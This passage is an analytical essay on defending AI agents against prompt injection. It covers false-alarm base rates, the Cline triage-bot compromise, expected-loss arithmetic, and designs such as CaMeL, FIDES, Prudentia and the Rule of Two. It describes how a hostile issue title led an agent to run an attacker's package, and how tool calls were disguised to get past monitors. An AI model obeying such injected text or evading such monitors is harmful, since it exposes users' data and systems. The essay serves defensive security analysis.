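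Layers of defence against prompt injection could plausibly share failures. A detector may be a language model trained on the same known attacks as the agent it protects, so both may miss the same unfamiliar ones. An attacker who knows about both layers can also search for texts that defeat both, so the proportion of shared failures can grow after the provider has measured it.

Testing the layers one after the other can reveal shared failures with less effort than testing the whole system. A tester collects 100 attacks that have beaten the first layer and runs them against the second. About one should get through if the layers fail independently, but about 11 should if a tenth of the first layer's failures also defeat the second.

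In Anthropic's browser test, auto mode stopped the attacks in all 71 scenarios where Claude Mythos 5 alone had failed. If auto mode normally missed 11% of such cases, the chance of that result would be well under 0.1%. This is good evidence that the model and auto mode shared few weaknesses against those attacks, though attacks designed to beat both might succeed more often.

### Fifty thousand false alarms

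Detection limits an attacker only if someone can act on the alarms, and most alarms may be false. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) explains why so many may be false, using a hypothetical small office network that produces a million log records a day. The network has two intrusions a day, and each affects ten records, so 20 records in a million are signs of an attack.

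Even if a detector catches every one of those records, a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 on the other 999,980 means that about two-thirds of its alarms are real. Axelsson then groups the records into 100,000 events, two of which are intrusions. At a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, there are about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of alarms are real. He cites research on power stations and factories suggesting that operators stop trusting an alarm well before that point.

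The paper is named after the error of ignoring the base rate, which here is the share of records that are hostile. There are so many harmless records that even a detector that is right about 99.9% of them raises more false alarms than there are intrusions.

The invented service with a million users reads 50 million documents a day, of which 500 are hostile, a lower base rate than in Axelsson's office. Suppose a detector catches 99% of the hostile documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would raise 495 true alarms and about 50,000 false ones a day, so about one alarm in 100 would be real. Spending a minute on each alarm would take about 105 people working eight-hour days.

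Catching the remaining 1% of hostile documents would add only five true alarms. To make half of the alarms real, the provider would have to reduce the false alarm rate from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000.

The harm from false alarms depends on what happens after a document is flagged. If the software only withholds the document from the assistant, an average user loses one harmless document every 20 days. Many people might accept that, particularly if they could still open the document themselves. If the provider instead blocks the sender, it will block about 100 innocent people for every attacker. A detector can therefore be accurate enough to lower p but too inaccurate to supply the d in the formula.

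*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every alarm or ignoring them all. The value of waiting for more evidence is easy to see in the invented service. Suppose that its 50 million daily documents come from 2.5 million senders, with 20 documents each, and that 25 of those senders are attackers who send only hostile ones. If false alarms are independent, blocking senders at different thresholds has these results:

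| Alarms before the provider blocks a sender | Innocent senders blocked per day | Attackers blocked per day |
|---|---|---|
| One | About 49,500 | 25 |
| Two | About 470 | 25 |
| Three | About 3 | 25 |

Repeated attempts help attackers succeed, but also make them easier to tell apart from innocent senders. However, a threshold of three gives every account at least three attempts, and an attacker who uses each account only twice will never reach it. False alarms are also unlikely to be fully independent. For example, a security newsletter that regularly quotes prompt injections could set off the detector every time.

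### The Cline compromise

In February 2026 someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding agent. The incident is a useful test of how much one injection can do, although the public accounts are incomplete on the most important point.

On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added a bot to their GitHub project to sort incoming bug reports. The bot used Claude Opus 4.5 and could execute commands on the machine it ran on. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it by filing a report, and the report's title went straight into its prompt.

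In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) showed that a hostile title could make the bot install a software package of the attacker's choice. The installation would run the attacker's code before the model could inspect it. Khan tested this on his own copy of the project, and the injection worked every time. Only 0.5% of attempts against the same model had succeeded in the Gray Swan competition, but that low average rate gave no protection in this weaker scenario. Installing a package is a normal step in programming, so the request may not have looked suspicious to the model.

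The bot's job had limited permissions and could not publish anything. But GitHub let it share a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that released a test version of Cline every night. An attacker could fill the cache with more than 10 gigabytes of junk, which would make GitHub delete the legitimate files, and then put altered files in their place. When the nightly job loaded these, it would run the attacker's code with access to the credentials for publishing Cline, which also worked for full releases.

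Khan reported the weakness on 1 January and tried several times to reach the company. He received no substantive reply and published his findings on 9 February. According to Cline's own account, Saoud Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But someone deleted the wrong credential for npm, the registry that distributes Cline's command-line version. On 17 February an intruder used the credential that still worked to publish version 2.3.0.

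| Step | What made it possible |
|---|---|
| The bot runs an outsider's code | Prompt injection, and a bot with command access that anyone could trigger |
| The code reaches the nightly release job | A cache shared between the two jobs |
| The code steals the power to publish full releases | Test-release credentials that also worked for full releases |
| The weakness stays open for 39 days after the report | No response from Cline to Khan's warnings |
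| The npm credential still works on 17 February | Deletion of the wrong credential eight days earlier |

Only the first step needed prompt injection. The others were ordinary security failures, and fixing any of several would have broken the chain.

It is also uncertain whether the intruder took the first step. Khan found unusual failures in the nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February, with signs of an attack tool he had published. He calls the bug-sorting bot the most obvious way in, but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. Rizwan describes the injection as something an attacker could have done and doesn't say how the credential was stolen. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a newsletter, states that the intruder exploited the injection after finding Khan's test copy. That is plausible, but neither Khan nor Cline confirms it.

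The traces support Bejtlich's argument and also show its limits. The failed jobs were visible more than two weeks before the unauthorised release, and Khan found them because he regularly checked the project from outside. The day after he published his findings, an anonymous person emailed him claiming to have working credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked them all. Cline needed to notice only one sign and had several, but it did not act on them well enough to stop the release.

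The harm was widespread but mild. Version 2.3.0 was available for about eight hours, and ThreatCluster's *Cline CLI npm Package Compromised, Installs OpenClaw on Developer Machines* (2026) cites a press figure of more than 4,000 downloads. The only change was a command that also installed OpenClaw, the open-source agent. According to The Hacker News (2026), the security firm Endor Labs rated the impact low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start its background service. The intruder could have included something worse, but Cline had successfully replaced the credentials for its more widely used editor extension, which had passed 5 million installs.

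In March 2026, an attacker used a similar theft to distribute a real backdoor. Help Net Security reports that the attacker stole a publishing credential for LiteLLM, a component of many agent frameworks, and released altered versions that people downloaded nearly 47,000 times in three hours. The attacker got the credential through a compromised automated job, and the article does not describe prompt injection as part of the theft.

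Cline has since removed the bug-sorting bot, stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm credentials with a system that ties each release to a specific automated job. Removing the bot closes the route Khan found, while the other two changes also protect releases from an intruder who gets in some other way.

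## Limiting what a successful attack can do

Two agents can have the same chance of compromise and very different amounts to lose. If one sorts email and the other pays invoices, the difference shows up only when the calculation includes the size of the loss:

expected loss = attempts × success rate × average loss per success

### A mislabelled email and an irreversible transfer

In this invented example, a company runs both agents. Each faces 1,000 attempts a year, and 0.5% of them succeed.

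| | Email sorter | Invoice payer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected compromises a year | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of at least one in a year | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Result of a compromise | A mislabelled email | An irreversible transfer |
| Loss per compromise | $2 | $400,000 |
| Expected loss a year | $10 | $2 million |

An attack will almost certainly succeed in both cases, but the company can ignore it in the first. Reducing the invoice payer's expected loss to $10 through model resistance alone would require an attack success rate of 1 in 40 million, far lower than anyone can demonstrate by testing.

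The average is also a poor guide when one loss would be ruinous. Suppose the success rate for the invoice payer falls to 0.01%, so the expected loss is $40,000 a year. If the agent saves the company $100,000 a year, the company gains $60,000 a year on average. But if it has only $300,000 in the bank, the first successful attack bankrupts it, and the chance of that within ten years is 63%. An insurer covering thousands of such companies could rely on the average, unless the same injected text worked against many of them at once.

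An enforced limit can remove the worst outcomes without making the model more resistant to attack. If the payment software accepts only registered suppliers, an attacker can still mislead the agent five times a year, but the money goes to a supplier who can return it. If each mistake takes $200 of staff time to fix, the expected annual loss falls from $2 million to $1,000.

Repeated attempts don't make a limit like this less effective. Aljumaily and colleagues tested two open Qwen models on 13 tasks, using a separate program (a monitor) to check each tool call. The strictest monitor allowed only the calls that the user's task required. With this monitor in place, the larger model proposed the attacker's action in 84% of attack runs, but the action went through in only 7.7%, all in a single task. The calculated success rate after ten attempts was still about 8%, compared with 85% when the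 only defence was a warning in the prompt.

Combining Spotlighting with a detector stopped every attack on the larger model but let through 10% of attacks on the smaller one. All the attacks were written in advance, so the test doesn't show how well the detector would work against an adaptive attacker.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates planning a task from reading outside text. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a supplier's latest invoice and email the total to Dana in accounts.

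1. A planning model sees the request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the emails. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the total and sends it to Dana.
2. Ordinary software runs the program.
3. When a step requires reading the invoice, the software passes it to a second, "quarantined" model that has no tools. This model returns a value in a fixed format, such as an amount of money.
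4. The software records where each value came from and who may see it, and checks these records against a policy before every tool call.

An injection in the invoice can make the second model return the wrong total. It can't add a step that forwards the whole mailbox, because the program was finished before any model read the invoice. If the recipient's address had come from the invoice, the software would have a record that a stranger supplied it and could block the email. CaMeL therefore reduces the success rate to zero for attacks that need an extra step or a forbidden transfer of data, provided the policy is right. Attacks that only change a permitted value can still work.

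Aljumaily and colleagues cite a completion rate of 77% for CaMeL on the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters. Developers also have to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, because the planning model writes its program without seeing any output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) treats this as a small, one-time job. More fundamentally, the plan can't depend on what the agent reads, which rules out requests such as "do whatever is on today's to-do list".

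### Labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that allows some plans to depend on outside text. FIDES attaches two labels to each piece of data. An integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. Data derived from several sources is trusted only if every source is trusted, and only people who may read every source may read it. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

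Before a tool call, software checks the labels against the tool's policy. One policy allows a consequential action only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to take it. Another allows data to leave only if every recipient has permission to read it.

The first policy would block most of a planning model's actions after the model reads a stranger's email. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted text in a variable, a named container that the planner can pass to a tool without reading the text. The planner can query a quarantined model about the text and restrict the answer to yes or no, which leaves an attacker little room to pass along instructions. The planner can also read the text itself, but then it can no longer freely take consequential actions.

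In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against a plain agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. The last result depends partly on the test setup, because they marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used, and a company labelling its own data has no list of the fields attackers will use.

The protection reduced task completion from 75% for the unprotected agent to 59% for FIDES in office work, and from 99% to 53% in banking, where many tasks involve following instructions in a file.

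Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons make enforced limits look worse than they are. The protected agents could never ask for help, while the unprotected agents took consequential actions without the approval from a person that a careful deployment would require. In their own tests on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, Kolluri and colleagues counted these approvals. The table gives their results for GPT-5, including those for Prudentia, their improved version of FIDES.

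| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent that asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7 |

With its approval requests switched off, the plain agent would complete about 72% of tasks without interruption, but it would have no protection. Prudentia completed about as many without interruption while enforcing its policies, so on this benchmark the loss in completed tasks from adding protection had almost disappeared.

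Prudentia does better because the model knows the policies and plans around them. It can also ask the user to endorse an email as trusted, so that a to-do list with ten items needs one decision instead of ten. With GPT-4o, the extra planning made a task cost four to ten times as much as with a plain agent that had labels but no variables, although the highest average cost was only about six cents.

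Developers can already try this approach. Microsoft (2026) includes FIDES in its Agent Framework as an experimental feature.

### Choosing two abilities out of three

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler rule for designing agents. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of three abilities in a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, reaching sensitive systems or private data, and changing things or communicating externally. If a task requires all three, the agent needs human supervision or another reliable check.

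In Meta's example, a spammer wants to use an email assistant to steal the contents of an inbox. Each way of satisfying the rule reduces a different term in the expected loss.

| Ability removed | Change to the email assistant | Main term reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | It reads email only from trusted senders | Attempts |
| Private data | It works in a test environment without real data | Loss per success |
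| Outside communication | It sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person checks the draft | Success rate of attacks that send data out |

The guarantee depends on the software removing the ability when it should. The software could fail to do so if, for example, an attacker controls a trusted sender's account or a colleague forwards a hostile message. The rule also applies to a single session, so an agent that keeps a memory between sessions could carry an injection from one into the next.

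Meta did not publish how often agents that follow the rule complete their tasks. Following the rule limits some agents more than others, depending on their job. A research assistant can work without the user's private files, but an email assistant that can't read messages from strangers is much less useful. Meta expects some popular uses to fit the rule badly, such as background tasks where stopping to ask a person would defeat the purpose.

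### Approvers face repeated attempts too

Human approval reduces the success rate for the actions it covers. If 0.5% of attempts get as far as an approval request and the approver misses one hostile request in ten, 0.05% of attempts succeed. Software enforces the pause, but the approver's decision is still a probabilistic defence, and its failures accumulate over many requests as a model's do. If misses are independent, an approver who misses 10% of hostile requests has a 65% chance of letting through at least one in ten, and an 88% chance of letting through at least one in 20.

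Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a compromised agent that kept asking a simulated human reviewer for approval, with no monitor to block forbidden actions. The reviewer initially caught 90% of hostile requests. A severe action still got through in 92.6% of runs when the reviewer never tired, and in every run when the reviewer did tire. Allowing only one approval request per task reduced the rate to 17.3%, while completion of harmless tasks fell from 99.5% to 95.4%. These results depend on assumptions about human attention, not on data from real approvers.

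Harmless requests are also a problem, because people get used to clicking "approve". In the invented service described earlier, with a million users, any one user's assistant is compromised about once in 5,500 years. If the assistant asks for approval 20 times a day, the user will see about 40 million legitimate requests for every hostile one, and is unlikely to keep reading each one carefully. Kolluri and colleagues call this confirmation fatigue, and it is a good reason to prefer seven approvals to 52.

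When users make fewer decisions, each one can matter more. If a Prudentia user endorses a hostile email by mistake, the software treats its text as trusted and stops requiring approval for the actions that follow. An attacker may also be able to influence what the approver sees, so Kolluri and colleagues recommend showing the data's source with labels the attacker can't change.

Approval also covers only the step that requires it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads customer records and drafts replies. A person who checks each reply before it is sent can't undo the agent's access to the records or stop it from disclosing them by another permitted route.

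### Harm within the rules

In tests by Aljumaily and colleagues, the attack that got past the strictest monitor made the agent write a false report about pressure readings. The user had asked for a report, so writing one was permitted, and no check on the tool call could show whether the report was true.

In a simulation of the same monitor with a fully compromised model, attacks succeeded in 23% of runs but caused an average harm of only 0.69 out of 10. That score depends on the type of tool, so writing any file counts as 3, even if an engineer reads in that file that a dangerous pressure is normal. Describing an attack as "mislabelling an email" can be just as misleading, because hiding one message about a contract deadline could cost far more than $2.

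False information can also reach the user directly. Costa and colleagues note that an email could make a quarantined model return an empty summary, and FIDES would deliver it without breaking any rule. Their guarantee also does not cover what an observer could infer from the order of an agent's actions.

Policies can contain mistakes. Aljumaily and colleagues tried 33 variations of forbidden tool calls, using tricks such as adding a second recipient or disguising a web address. A simple set of checks would have let 18 through, a more careful set 6, and the strictest monitor 1. The labels that mark data as trusted can also be wrong. In one of Costa and colleagues' banking tests, the agent changed a password because a transaction looked suspiciously large. The policy allowed this because it treated transaction amounts as trusted, even though whoever sends a payment chooses the amount.

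An organisation can look for mistakes like these and correct them, and a correction lasts until someone changes the system. But the organisation can't inspect a model in the same way to find every prompt injection that might work.

### The dispute over an acceptable rate

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. If an agent has all three, he does not accept a low attack success rate as a substitute for removing one. He advises people who combine tools from different makers to avoid the trifecta entirely.

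Willison objects to relying on a low success rate when the loss is permanent. He maintained this objection even though he took the failure of 6,000 attack emails sent to the OpenClaw agent as a sign that training works. The objection doesn't apply to the email sorter, because a successful attack can only make it mislabel messages.

OpenAI took a different approach with Atlas, its browser agent, which can have all three abilities. In December 2025, OpenAI said that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. It planned to keep making successful attacks harder by searching for attacks itself, training the agent to resist them, and monitoring for real-world attacks. It wanted users to be able to trust the agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. OpenAI also advised users to stay logged out of accounts the agent didn't need, give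 it specific instructions, and check its confirmation requests carefully.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison with scams misleading. The comparison works best for losses like card fraud, where a bank can refund the customer and spread the cost over millions of others. It works less well for a leaked medical record, which a refund can't undo, or for a text that compromises thousands of assistants on the same day. Many companies also back up their fraud training by requiring a second signature on large payments, however sensible the first signer is.

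OpenAI's later advice gives more weight to such limits. In March 2026, OpenAI recommended designing systems to limit the impact of manipulation even when some attacks succeed. Its August guide advises companies to identify the most consequential action an agent can take before it needs another independent decision. In one example, text in a code repository tells an agent to install unapproved software and disable a security test. The guide describes instructions to the agent as a weak defence on their own and relies on repository rules to block both changes.

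OpenAI has also introduced Lockdown Mode, which restricts the network requests an attacker could use to send data out of ChatGPT. Injections can still make ChatGPT's answers wrong. Willison approved of the feature because the ability to send data out is usually the easiest part of the trifecta to remove.

The remaining disagreement is mainly about general-purpose agents that keep all three abilities and rely on training, monitoring and confirmation requests. Part of it is factual, because the managed-risk approach is more convincing if providers find and fix weaknesses faster than attackers exploit them, if most losses are small and reversible, and if compromises are spread out over time. Nobody has published good figures for the losses.

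How much enforced limits would hinder everyday use is also uncertain. In another test by Kolluri and colleagues, Prudentia blocked every attack on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites without asking for any approvals. But the only tasks were posting a comment or upvoting a post, so the agent never had to act on a page's contents. There would be little reason to risk going without enforced limits if they worked as well for ordinary browsing. But if most useful tasks depend on the contents of web pages, the limits would block much of what people want from a browser agent or bring back frequent approvals.

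Better data wouldn't settle the whole dispute, because people value the possible losses differently. If a compromise costs $5,000, the invented service's yearly risk of 1 in 5,500 means an expected loss of about 91 cents a year, which many people would accept for an assistant that saves them hours of work. A journalist whose inbox names a confidential source might refuse the same odds, because no compensation could undo the exposure. The source would also bear much of the harm, without having a say in whether an agent could read the emails.
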